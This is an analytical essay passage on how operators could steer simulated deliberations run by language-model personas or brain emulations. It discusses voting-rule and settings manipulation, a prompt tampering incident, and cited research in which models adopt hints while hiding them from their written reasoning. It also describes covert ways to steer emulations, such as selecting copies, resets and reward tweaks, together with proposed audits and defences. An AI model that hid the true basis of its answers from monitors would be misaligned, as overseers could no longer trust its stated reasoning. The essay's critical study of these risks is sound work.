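These groups were doing something much simpler than reflecting on values. In the simple tasks, agents saw only what the others had chosen, not why, and the theory treats every opinion as a choice from a fixed list. Giving reasons could make agents agree more slowly, or it could make a shared leaning sound more convincing. The experiments do show that a model whose individual answers pass a bias test can still produce a heavily biased group.

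### When to stop and how to count

The rule for when a discussion stops determines which opinions count as its result. In Jang and colleagues' simulation of the Korean nuclear panel, the citizens run by GPT-6-luna favoured resuming construction after reading both sides but opposed it after debating. An operator could justify stopping before the debate by arguing that simulated debate distorts opinions, or after it by arguing that debate improves them.

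Counting offers a similar choice. Suppose 100 simulated deliberators consider whether to spend most of humanity's resources on people alive now (A), to split them evenly (B) or to save most for future generations (C). They end with these invented rankings:

| Number of deliberators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

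Three respectable voting rules give three different winners from the same opinions. If the option with the most first choices wins, the answer is A. If the two leading options go to a second round, B drops out, its 25 supporters move to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40. If the options face each other in pairs, B wins, because it beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35.

Human assemblies face the same problem, but they usually fix the voting rule before they vote, and a second vote is expensive. An operator of simulated deliberators can store the final rankings, apply every rule within seconds, and then justify whichever one gave the answer they preferred.

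### Hundreds of defensible settings

The combined effect of these decisions is hard to predict, even for someone with no wish to steer the result. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins measured how much ordinary settings change the results of simulated surveys. The first study used 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one about whether people generally get what they deserve and one about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Models simulated their answers under 252 combinations of settings, which varied the model (nine were used), the temperature or amount of reasoning, the demographic detail supplied and the number of questions asked at once.

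The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.26 in the real answers and between −0.40 and 0.78 in the simulated ones. Small changes could alter the finding. With GPT-3.5, full demographic detail and one question at a time, the correlation was 0.24 at a temperature of 1, zero at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Depending on the temperature, a researcher could have reported a positive link, no link or a negative one while describing the method honestly.

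The human correlation was also uncertain because it came from only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split them into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulations were typically off by 0.26. So the study doesn't show that simulated answers are worse than a small human sample, but it does show that researchers have plenty of room to pick a result through their choice of settings.

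The second study reran a simulation from a well-known 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, in which a model predicted Americans' answers to one survey question from their answers to the others. The test was whether links between answers, such as the link between party and vote, were as strong in the simulated data as in the real data. The original simulation had matched the human pattern with a correlation of 0.72. Cummins tried 66 alternative settings on the first 500 respondents. Among the 53 that gave enough usable output, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

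The best settings for one task were not the best for another. GPT-3.5 with full detail and a temperature of 1.5 did best in the second study but was in the bottom third for recovering the correlation in the first. An operator therefore can't choose settings just by copying what worked elsewhere, and critics have no agreed standard to hold the operator to.

Some settings also changed which respondents were counted, because models sometimes refused to guess a person's race, age or gender, or replied in the wrong format. Across the 66 settings, the number of respondents with a complete set of simulated answers ranged from none to all 500, with a median of 338. In a deliberation, a rule for discarding faulty replies would also determine who gets a vote, and the people it excludes might share opinions that the model tends not to express.

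Cummins warns against assuming that these results apply to simulations of interacting agents, because both studies used only survey questions. But a deliberation has its own settings, and more of them than a survey has.

### Reporting one run out of thirty

Suppose an operator has three acceptable briefing texts, two acceptable chairs and five acceptable points at which to stop. That makes 30 versions of the same deliberation. If each version independently has a 10% chance of giving the verdict the operator wants, the chance that at least one does is

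1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

So a conclusion that simulated deliberators would reach only one time in ten is almost certain to appear in at least one version. The operator can expect about three favourable versions, and has a 59% chance of getting at least three. With three, it could publish one as the main result and the other two as evidence that the result holds when the chair or briefing changes. Readers would see three runs that agree and could not know about the others.

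Real versions share a model and often the same personas, so they give the operator less to choose from than 30 independent runs would. The same is true of base models that lean the same way. The operator would still have a high chance of getting the result they want where small changes in the settings change the result a lot, as they did in Cummins's first study. Publishing the settings before the first run, as Cummins recommends, would remove much of the operator's freedom to choose.

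### A prompt that changed without notice

The persona and scaffolding prompts are text files that someone can change while a deliberation is running. Someone made this kind of change to a public chatbot in May 2025. On 14 May, Grok, which xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

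Users noticed this change quickly because the remarks were conspicuous and had nothing to do with their questions. An instruction telling simulated deliberators to give a little more weight to one kind of argument could be harder to notice, because their remarks would stay on topic and the public would not be talking to them while they debated. One line added to a shared prompt would reach all of them. Publishing the prompts helps only if outsiders can confirm that the model received exactly the published text.

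## How could anyone tell steering from honest reflection?

The change to Grok's prompt was easy to condemn because it broke the company's own rules, but most influence over simulated deliberators breaks no rule. Influence alone can't be what makes steering wrong, because every model influences the deliberators it simulates. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Fisher and colleagues whose title describes political neutrality in AI as impossible, though the paper offers a way to approximate neutrality.

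Suppose one of the source people is a dairy farmer who said in her interview that animals are property and that she hated sending calves to slaughter. Her simulated counterpart starts from the same views. After a thousand rounds it favours legal standing for animals, which would let someone sue on an animal's behalf. Its final speech could be the same whether it followed an argument that began with the calves or drifted to the underlying model's default.

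The working definition of steering is shaping conclusions by means other than reasons the source people would accept. This doesn't settle the farmer's case because it doesn't specify whether she must accept the reasons now or only after thinking about them for as long as her counterpart has. It might be better to ask what the operator intended, whether a different model would reach the same conclusion, and whether the farmer's views changed through a process that people accept.

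### What the operator intended

Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but it matters little for judging whether the conclusion is the deliberator's own. As with fine-tuning, deliberate and accidental steering can produce the same transcript. If the conclusion isn't really the farmer's when an operator chose the model for its sympathy to animals, it also isn't hers when the operator chose the same model because it was cheap.

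Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) considers a test that judges persuasion by its method, not its motive. A method is more suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, as with an orator who could convince an audience of anything. Tuning often fails this test. For example, Brockers and colleagues moved a model's fixed point on climate change by training it on messages with very different opinions.

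Carlsmith doesn't think the test is enough. People become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few would call that brainwashing. Some ideas might also take hold of people because of their content, as a persuasive but corrupting novel might. In the farmer's case, the test would catch a model that someone could just as easily have tuned against animals, but would miss one whose ordinary training happened to make it sympathetic to them.

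### Whether the conclusion would survive another model

The farmer's values don't depend on which company's model runs the simulation. If her simulated counterpart favours legal standing under one model but not under another, the model seems to have partly determined the conclusion. This test needs no evidence about anyone's motives, and it works well against an operator who has secretly tuned a single model.

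Swapping the model is a less useful test when the models share a leaning. All six models in Jang and colleagues' nuclear debate ended with a majority view that the real panel had rejected, so switching among them would not have changed that conclusion. Models also differ in ability. A weaker one might lose track of the argument after 300 rounds or miss an objection that a stronger one would find, and the conclusion would then change for a reason unrelated to bias.

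Honest reflection may also have more than one end point. Carlsmith's essay discusses the view that people should value what an idealised version of themselves would value, for example one with full information and unlimited time to think. Simulated reflection on behalf of source people relies on a similar hope. He objects that the idealised version may depend on the path taken. In his example, someone meets a partner who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, then reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. With a different partner, the same person might have ended up with different values, and more information wouldn't necessarily make the two sets of values converge.

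The simulated farmer might likewise end up in different places depending on whether it heard about animal suffering in round 10 or round 900. Suppose honest reflection would lead it to favour legal standing in 60% of runs, whichever model is used. The chance that two runs agree is then

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

so a run on a second model would contradict the first almost half the time without any steering. A single disagreement therefore proves very little. A critic would need many runs of each model, and a gap between them much larger than the variation within each.

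Carlsmith thinks some answers can still be ruled out, because a person's idealised versions might disagree about a great deal and yet all reject some things, such as filling the universe with as much helium as possible. A conclusion that only one model produces deserves suspicion for the same reason. But honest reflection could easily lead to different answers on legal standing for animals. In such cases, Carlsmith argues, people can't just look up what their ideal selves would say. They have to choose, and the choice partly makes them who they are. The real farmer doesn't make that choice in a simulation. The underlying model's output determines the answer wherever her record and the arguments leave it open.

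### Whether people would accept the process

Hewitt and colleagues propose the deliberative poll as a standard that doesn't require agreement on the right answer. A deliberative poll, such as America in One Room, surveys a random sample of citizens before and after balanced briefings and discussion. The researchers argue that people who change their minds this way mostly do so for reasons they endorse. People who disagree about animals could still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

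The benchmark uses 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. For the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the topics, and a control group talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views.

After the conversations, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, both on political questions (p = 0.02) and on questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such pattern. These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation but don't measure how strong the link is. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, but not after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to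 hear, though they didn't test this.

The benchmark evaluates a process by its results, so a model could match the polls for the wrong reasons, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. A model steered only on animals could also do well overall, because the benchmark covers 65 proposals about taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. And a mismatch doesn't prove harm, because a model might give people better information than the poll did.

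The six models had "strikingly similar" effects on opinion. This is weak evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, too few to reveal small differences. We would also expect similar effects if the models shared a leaning.

A larger obstacle is that the participants were real people who could ignore the model, while the farmer's counterpart gets both its objections and its replies from the same source. No human panel has deliberated for a thousand rounds, so there is no human result to compare the counterpart's conclusion with. Even ordinary polls go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. In the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, they call for a continual supply of new polls and plan to develop simulated users to stand in for human participants and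 check them against experimental data. If the model behind those users shared a leaning with the model under test, the benchmark could miss some of the influence it is meant to detect.

One possible sign of a shared push is who ends up agreeing with whom. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two online deliberative polls with 7,871 participants in all, across 32 countries. They asked whether deliberation reshuffles people's positions relative to each other or moves everyone in parallel. Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation,

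τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of people who keep the same order before and after deliberation, and D is the number who swap. The table shows an invented panel of five, with support for legal standing on a ten-point scale.

| | A | B | C | D | E | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | – |
| After a pull towards a default of 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
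| After a reshuffle | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.4 |

Both panels end with the same average and spread and differ only in τ. The toy model of drift always gives τ = 1 when everyone has the same w above zero, because it moves each person the same fraction of the way to the default. A high τ in a simulated panel would therefore be a warning of steering but not proof, since one very good argument might also move everyone in parallel. A low τ isn't reassuring, because random errors also change people's order.

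Judging the process by how the discussion reads is less promising. In *Can LLMs deliberate?*, groups of models produced a narrower range of perspectives than human groups, scoring 6.5 against 18.8 on the benchmark's diversity measure. Deliberation also moved the models' views further apart, while it brought people's views closer together. The researchers warn that high-quality discussion can hide these differences.

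### Could either farmer notice?

The simulated farmer could check its own reasoning, but the same model would do the reasoning and the checking. An argument that suits the model's default would probably look sound both times. Thinking longer may not help much. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that explicit deliberation made the models' moral verdicts only slightly more stable.

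Moral growth is also hard to recognise in a simulated person. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic dilemmas. They had another model sort more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for human adults. Telling a model to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

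If the simulated farmer talks about dignity and universal rights, a reader could mistake the model's usual way of speaking for a change of heart. Some models in that study also gave high-minded reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. However, the study did not test models playing a farmer, and a rich persona record might produce plainer reasons.

The real farmer can read the conclusion and reject it. She can spot mistakes about her own life better than anyone else, but her rejection of the conclusion itself is less informative, because she would also reject some real moral progress. Many slaveholders would have rejected the case for abolition, even if someone had reached it honestly. Suppose she would reject 80% of the surprising conclusions that honest reflection might reach, and 90% of those that came from steering. If the probability of steering was 50% beforehand, her rejection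 raises it only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

Showing her the thousand rounds in small steps might help her accept a conclusion she would refuse if she saw it all at once, but it would help a patient manipulator just as much. Carlsmith points out that someone turned into a maker of paperclips may well endorse the process that changed them, so their approval afterwards can't justify it.

A better test is whether the real farmer would still accept the change after learning what caused it. One of Carlsmith's examples is a woman who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a wish to impress a friend. Suppose the farmer learned that her counterpart changed its mind only in versions of the model trained on a particular set of documents. She might well reject the conclusion, even if she had found the arguments attractive. This suggests a sharper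 definition of steering as any influence whose results the source people would stop accepting once they understood how it worked. Honest reflection could still reach surprising moral conclusions, but applying the definition requires someone to find the cause and explain it to the source people.

### Reasons in the transcript, and causes in the model

A transcript may not show what caused a simulated farmer's conclusion, even though it records every reason the farmer gave. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written reasoning is not enough to explain its answer. In one experiment they review, researchers put an answer in the prompt as a hint, and models usually adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

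Both models are from early 2025, and some researchers think that such tests overstate the problem. But one case they describe shows how deception can arise without any single step being a lie. A prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, and an analysis of its internal computation found that it had worked backwards from the hint to get the numbers it needed. A model's default could work like that hint, with a thousand rounds of argument leading the simulated farmer to a conclusion the model already favoured.

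Transcripts may deserve more trust than this. On hard problems, a model may need its written steps to reach an answer, and the steps then help cause it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by inserting errors into a model's reasoning and checking whether they affect what follows, and concludes that the difficulty of the task matters. In a long deliberation, each speech similarly responds to the text of earlier ones, so deleting the discussion of the calves might change the ending. But the text doesn't show why the model raised that argument rather than another, or why the simulated farmer found it convincing.

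The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models on subjects such as heart disease, employee turnover and road-accident dilemmas. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

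gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises predictors' accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of the 20 points left to gain, or 30%. Every model's own explanations produced gains, ranging from 11% to 37%, and helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle against taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

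A critic could question the simulated farmer in the same way. If it says that animals need legal standing because they can suffer, it should say the same about any other animal it believes can suffer. If it makes an exception for fish without a reason, suffering probably isn't the real basis for its view.

Passing this test would show only that the stated principle guides the verdicts. A model with a steady sympathy for animals would pass easily because its explanations would be accurate, but the principle could still be the model's own and not one the farmer would have reached. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work that points to a related gap, which is that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves key factors out of its reasoning.

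The operator can see more than any reader of the transcript, but may not know the cause either. Tuning can have side effects that nobody checks for, as happened with Costa and Vicente's secure-code models, and an operator who rents a closed model can't examine its training at all. Operators are also less likely to look for a fault when they find the conclusion sensible, so one who already cares about animals might not investigate the farmer.

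### Teachers and moderators steer people too

Human deliberation also depends on who runs it. Someone selects the briefing materials for a deliberative poll, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere". The real farmer's belief that animals are property also came from somewhere, perhaps her parents, her neighbours or the law. According to this objection, a simulated farmer shaped by a model is no worse off than a real one shaped by her upbringing.

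The usual reply is that human influences are many and differ, while one model may produce every participant, the moderator and the summaries. Suppose each influence pushes opinion by a random amount with standard deviation β, and any two pushes have correlation ρ. With K equal influences, the standard deviation of the average push is

β√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If β is one point, a single model gives a typical push of one point. Fifty teachers give a typical push of 0.14 points if their leanings are independent, and 0.56 points if their leanings have a correlation of 0.3.

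The reply is right about which side has the advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on how much the teachers differ. People of the same century can share a moral blind spot that no number of teachers would correct. A national curriculum or a state broadcaster also reaches everyone at once, and people distrust them for much the same reason. A model, on the other hand, learns from a vast number of authors who disagree, although later training gives it a single default.

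Human students can also leave the classroom and meet people their teacher didn't shape, but the simulated farmer may never hear from anyone outside the model. Barez and colleagues add that developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its aims out of its stated reasoning, whereas people aren't normally trained to do this.

The disclosure test applies to teachers and models alike. A student who learns that her teacher chose the reading list can usually still accept what she read, because she can look for the books he left out. The real farmer could do something similar if she knew which model produced her counterpart and could hear the arguments other models would have raised. Otherwise, she would have to take the operator's word that her counterpart changed its mind because of the calves and not because of the model.

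## Are brain emulations harder to steer?

The simulated farmer gets its character, its arguments and its ability to check them from one language model. An emulated farmer would get all of these from a copy of the real farmer's brain, so no developer's training would shape its opinions. But whoever controlled the computer it ran on could influence it in ways that don't work on a living farmer. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the arguments on both sides rest on predictions about how such a system would work, not on experiments.

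### A scan and a program to run it

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap for the technology. A machine would scan a particular brain in fine detail, and software would turn the images into a database of the brain's parts, including its neurons and their shapes and connections. A program called the emulator would then simulate the activity of the whole brain by applying rules for how each part affects the others from moment to moment.

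The roadmap distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only has to match results. If x(t) is the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output, then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation reproduces O to within some tolerance, while an emulation also reproduces f, the steps by which one state leads to the next. A language model that answers surveys as the farmer would is a simulation in this sense, however accurate its answers.

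An emulation's rules apply to small parts of the brain, so an operator can run it without understanding how a brain produces beliefs. The operator of the emulated farmer, for example, might not know which parts of its brain hold the view that animals are property. That makes the view hard to edit directly, but it also makes any edits hard for an inspector to find.

An emulated brain needs a simulated body and surroundings too. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people cut off from sensation develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. Another layer of software would allocate computing power, keep backups and collect diagnostic data.

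### Where the technology stands in 2026

The most advanced brain emulation claim concerns a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company Eon Systems connected a model of over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses (the connections between neurons) to a virtual body, which showed several behaviours. Eon published the code for its brain model, which follows a 2024 *Nature* paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Eon had not released the link between brain and body, the new part of its claim, so outsiders could not check that part.

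SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its details came from databases of cell types and connections, so it is probably closer to a typical mouse than to a copy of any particular one.

Brain mapping is getting cheaper. In 2023, a Wellcome Trust report estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain's connections would cost at least $7 billion and take up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* says that better microscopy, coloured labels for neurons and automated tracing now offer a way to do it in about five years for $100 million. It predicts that the first human brain emulation will run within the next few decades. Saad (2025) is more cautious, describing progress towards detailed human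 emulation as modest and saying that such emulation may not be feasible for decades.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly 700,000 times as many as Eon's fly, and emulating one would also take far more computing power. The 2008 roadmap estimates 10¹⁸ calculations per second if a fairly simple model of firing neurons is enough, and 10²² if the emulator has to track electrical activity inside each cell. Fugaku manages about 4 × 10¹⁷, so emulating one person at normal speed would take between 2.5 and 25,000 such machines, and running the emulation a thousand times faster would take a thousand times as many. These rough estimates suggest that the first emulated people might think more slowly than living ones, which would remove the main reason for using them in a long reflection.

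### What an operator could do to an emulated person

The simplest way to steer an emulation is to control its experiences without altering its brain. Everything the emulated farmer sees, hears and touches comes from software, so the operator decides whom it meets and what news it gets. A language-model persona also depends on its operator for briefings, but the operator of an emulation could supply years of experience. The emulated farmer might hand-raise calves for a decade, or spend the decade without seeing an animal. Either experience might change its view of legal standing for animals without anyone lying to it.

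An operator could also adjust how the emulation feels. Sandberg and Bostrom mention simulated drugs and brain stimulation as signals that an operator could introduce directly. They also expect an emulator to need a model of neuromodulators, chemicals that affect mood, learning and perception, so a drug-like change might amount to altering a few numbers. Qualia Computing's blog post *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017) makes the same point about hedonic tone, which is how pleasant or unpleasant experience is. An operator could give the emulated farmer a faint feeling of warmth whenever the discussion turned to animal rights, and the farmer would probably attribute it to the arguments.

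Bostrom discusses the same technique, adjusting an emulation's motives, under the name "emulation modulation" as one way to give machines good values. An operator who used it to make deliberators calmer or kinder might sincerely see this as a safety measure.

Such changes would be hard to aim at one opinion. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects most experiments that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill. But an operator with enough time and computing power could try each change on a copy, delete the failures and keep the few that worked, without understanding why they worked.

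An operator could also steer emulations without changing the brain, by choosing which ones to copy. Shulman describes making emulations more productive by teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. An operator could select for opinions instead. Suppose that after a month of thought, the views of 1,000 copies of the farmer vary with a standard deviation of half a point on a ten-point scale. The copy most favourable to animals will on average be about 1.6 points above the typical one. If the operator makes 1,000 copies of that one and repeats the process twice more, the view moves by almost five points in total, as long as each shift lasts and new copies vary as much as the old ones.

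The emulated farmer would really have thought every step in that sequence. An inspector who confirmed that the scan and the emulator were accurate and unaltered would find nothing wrong with the surviving copy, because the steering would have been done by discarding other copies.

Resetting, by contrast, prevents change. According to Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)*, whoever builds a virtual community could program it to return to an earlier state if, say, a different religion became dominant. The post draws on *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a society of emulations, though the post's author finds the book too specific in many places and doesn't expect a real society of emulations to resemble it much. Resetting requires only the ability to save and restore the community's state, so it doesn't depend on Hanson's details.

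Suppose an emulated community has a 2% chance each year of adopting a view that the operator dislikes. Without intervention, it would have an 87% chance of doing so within a century. If the software restores an earlier state whenever the community adopts the view, the surviving record will show a hundred years of debate in which the view never caught on. Readers could mistake this for strong evidence against the view.

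Shulman sees resets as a way to keep emulations trustworthy. Copies of one person might develop different values as their experiences diverged, so an organisation could thoroughly test a saved copy, use it briefly and then replace it with a fresh one. This would suit a guard or a treaty inspector, but it would defeat the purpose of a long reflection because participants would lose whatever they had learned.

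Finally, someone could tamper with the emulator. A slight change in how it models a reward chemical could make every participant a little easier to please. As with a tuned language model, adding participants would not dilute the effect. The change could also be accidental, since programmers will look for shortcuts that save computing power and nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation needs.

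### Emulations and language models compared

| | Language-model persona | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| What one change reaches | Everybody, if it is to the model; one person, if it is to a persona record | Everybody, if it is to the emulator; one person, if it is to a scan |
| Where the person's dispositions come from | The persona record, plus the model's guesses about what the record omits | The scan, plus estimates of what the scan missed |
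| What anyone can check against the original | Past answers, and her reaction to the conclusion if she is alive | Recordings from before the scan, and possibly nothing later |
| Who could notice steering | The operator, and outsiders who can test the model | The operator, people who knew the original, and the emulated person if nobody has erased the memory |
| What a second party could rerun | The same record on another model, which changes part of the person | The same scan on another emulator, given access to the scan and enough computing power |

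Language models have the advantage in the row about checking against the original. Park and colleagues could question their participants again two weeks later. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it much harder to scan a living brain than to slice a preserved one, so the first emulations would probably be of people who had died or who died in the process. If the real farmer were dead, nobody could tell her what had changed her emulation's mind, so the disclosure test would be impossible. People who knew her could say whether the emulation seemed like her, but they might not know what she would have thought of a new argument.

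### Keeping the person and replacing the program

The best argument for emulations is in the row about reruns. An emulated deliberator's output depends on the database from the scan, the emulator program, and everything the deliberator experiences. A critic could write a different emulator and run it with the same database and experiences. When a language model simulates a person from a persona record, the model also supplies everything about the person that the record leaves out, so replacing the model changes the person as well as the program.

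This separation already exists for simpler brains. In a personal blog post, *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft*, Pinheiro (2026) says that programmers put versions of a fly's nervous system into video games, trading bots and web browsers within weeks of it being mapped. This shows that the map can move between programs, but not that the fly behaves the same way in each, which is what a critic would need.

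Suppose two teams write emulators independently, and each team runs the farmer and a vet through the same deliberation many times. The invented results are average support scores for legal standing on a ten-point scale.

| Emulated person | Team A's emulator | Team B's emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 7 | 5 |
| Vet | 6 | 4 |

Changing the program lowers both people's support by two points, so at least one emulator has a bias of its own. In the same table for language models, a gap between models could arise because they bias the debate differently or because they start with different versions of the farmer. Jang and colleagues' six models already differed widely before their simulated panellists had read or debated anything. Moving an emulated person between accurate emulators should not change what that person already thinks, so a gap that large between emulators at the start would prove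 that at least one was faulty.

Critics could then look for the faulty one. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest using the most detailed model possible as a "gold standard" and testing how far a simpler one can depart from it before the difference becomes noticeable. They also suggest recording sensory signals, which researchers could replay to different versions of the same emulation. Language models have no equivalent of greater detail, because a larger model may be more capable but doesn't represent the farmer more closely.

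One weakness of the argument is that tiny differences can grow until two accurate emulations of the same brain reach different conclusions. A single disagreement would therefore prove as little as it does with language models. The teams would have to compare many runs, which few critics could afford.

Two emulation teams could also make the same mistake. In 2008 scientists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators and were still finding others. If both teams left out a chemical that matters for guilt, their results could agree closely and still be wrong.

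The scan and the emulator are also less separate than they appear in the formula. Somebody has to convert the scan's images into numbers that a particular emulator can use, and the roadmap cites experiments in which different settings for a neuron's electrical properties produced the same activity. Numbers chosen to work well in one emulator might work badly in another. A critic would therefore want the original images, or the brain slices, which some scanning methods could preserve.

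### When a trained model fills the gaps

A sceptic could add that real scans will have gaps, and that a trained model is the obvious tool for filling them. If that model has a default, as a language model does, it will have partly written the emulated farmer after all.

Sandberg and Bostrom expect brain scans to have gaps. One cutting method they discuss damages strips of tissue up to five micrometres wide, about a hundred times the width of the thinnest nerve fibres. They propose replacing lost data with probable values and filling large holes with generic neurons. They say the hardest and least understood step is estimating each part's properties from images. Some inactive synapses look just like active ones under an electron microscope, so even a scan without gaps could leave much to infer.

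More recent work suggests the same. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* summarises a review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues, who argue that measurement limits digital brain copies more than computing power does. They expect models of individual human brains to combine detailed maps of small regions, statistics about typical wiring and brain scans of the person. Much of the fine structure would then come from other people's brains. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that departures from the typical pattern may matter especially for reproducing a particular person. A model trained on many brains to fill in the missing structure would tend to smooth out these departures.

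How serious this is depends on whether the trained model acts once or continuously. The toy model of drift gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the real farmer's position is 9, the scan determines 90% of the emulated farmer's starting view, and the filler supplies the rest. Changing the filler's default from 3 to 7 moves the starting view by 0.4 points, and the filler plays no part in the debate that follows. If a language model instead closed 1% of the gap to its default in every round, the same change to its default would move the final view by 3.8 points after 300 rounds.

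The 90% figure is invented, and nobody knows how missing tissue would translate into missing opinions. The contrast holds only if the emulator contains no trained parts. If programmers replaced its slow calculations with a network trained to predict what neurons do, any bias in that network would act at every step, and the problem would return in full.

Some projects plan to train the whole model. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and says that questions remain about its usefulness and feasibility. Such a model might predict a brain's activity very well. But unless it also reproduced the intermediate steps that produce that activity, it would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and a critic could not replace the program and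 keep the person.

Gap-filling at least leaves a record, because the scanning team can list which parts of the database came from tissue and which from the model. The team can then fill the gaps several times with different models and run the deliberation on each version. If the emulated farmer favours legal standing in about the same share of runs whichever model is used, the choice of model probably did not determine the result. If the share changes from 70% to 20% between models, the conclusion depends on a part of the brain that nobody measured.

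### Where emulations are safer, and where they are not

Brain emulations would be much less prone to accidental steering than language-model personas. A good emulator would have no opinions to pass on, and the emulated participants would disagree for the same reasons as the people they were copied from. They should also respond to pressure from others about as much as living people do, whereas the personas often conform too readily.

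The rules of discussion would probably matter just as much. An impatient chair, a biased reading list or a convenient voting rule can influence living people, so each could influence accurate copies of them. Choosing whose brains to scan would give an operator the same power as choosing whose interviews to use.

Emulations could be more vulnerable than language models to deliberate steering by whoever controls the computer. With either, an operator could rerun a debate from any point and keep the branch they prefer. A selected copy of an accurate emulation would look like the farmer's own considered judgement. A language-model debate would carry less authority, because readers have reason to doubt that the persona speaks for the farmer. If emulated people can suffer, an operator could also threaten them. *Secure homes for digital people* begins with the fear that someone could steal a person's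 code and run many copies "in horrible conditions".

*Secure homes for digital people* describes how to protect an emulated person by running them inside encrypted software, a "home", which lets them decide what to see and hear and stops anyone else from altering their mental state. The strongest form of the encryption would currently slow the computation by a factor of around ten billion. The essay suggests that better methods might reduce this to a factor of two, though ten or ten thousand is also plausible.

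Even with encryption, an attacker could save a snapshot, replay it with a billion different inputs and keep the one that drew the desired response. The proposed solution is a small tamper-resistant device that signs each input together with a count, then raises the count by one. The home accepts only inputs with the right signature and number. If an operator restores the farmer from step 500 after the device has reached 900, the device can no longer sign anything for step 500. This defence depends on who made the device, and it cannot protect a copy that someone took before the person moved into the home.

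This protection conflicts with the best reason for preferring emulations. A critic has to copy the farmer to run it on a second emulator, and the home prevents copying. The emulated farmer could give permission, but an operator who had already steered it might have taught it to refuse. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that openness would make the technology safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, and might make it more dangerous if they can't. That suggests publishing the emulator for anyone to examine while keeping the scans private.

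Shulman offers a way to monitor an operator without releasing anyone's scan. Rival states could enforce a treaty with joint teams of emulations, with each state supplying copies it trusts. An open-source program would protect the team from tampering, every member could inspect the incoming signals, and any member could alert the outside world. A similar team inside an emulated deliberation could watch for resets, deleted copies and doctored surroundings. The team would need an independent record of how much computing the operator had used, because an operator who could reset the deliberators could also reset their observers.

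## What could an audit of the model find?

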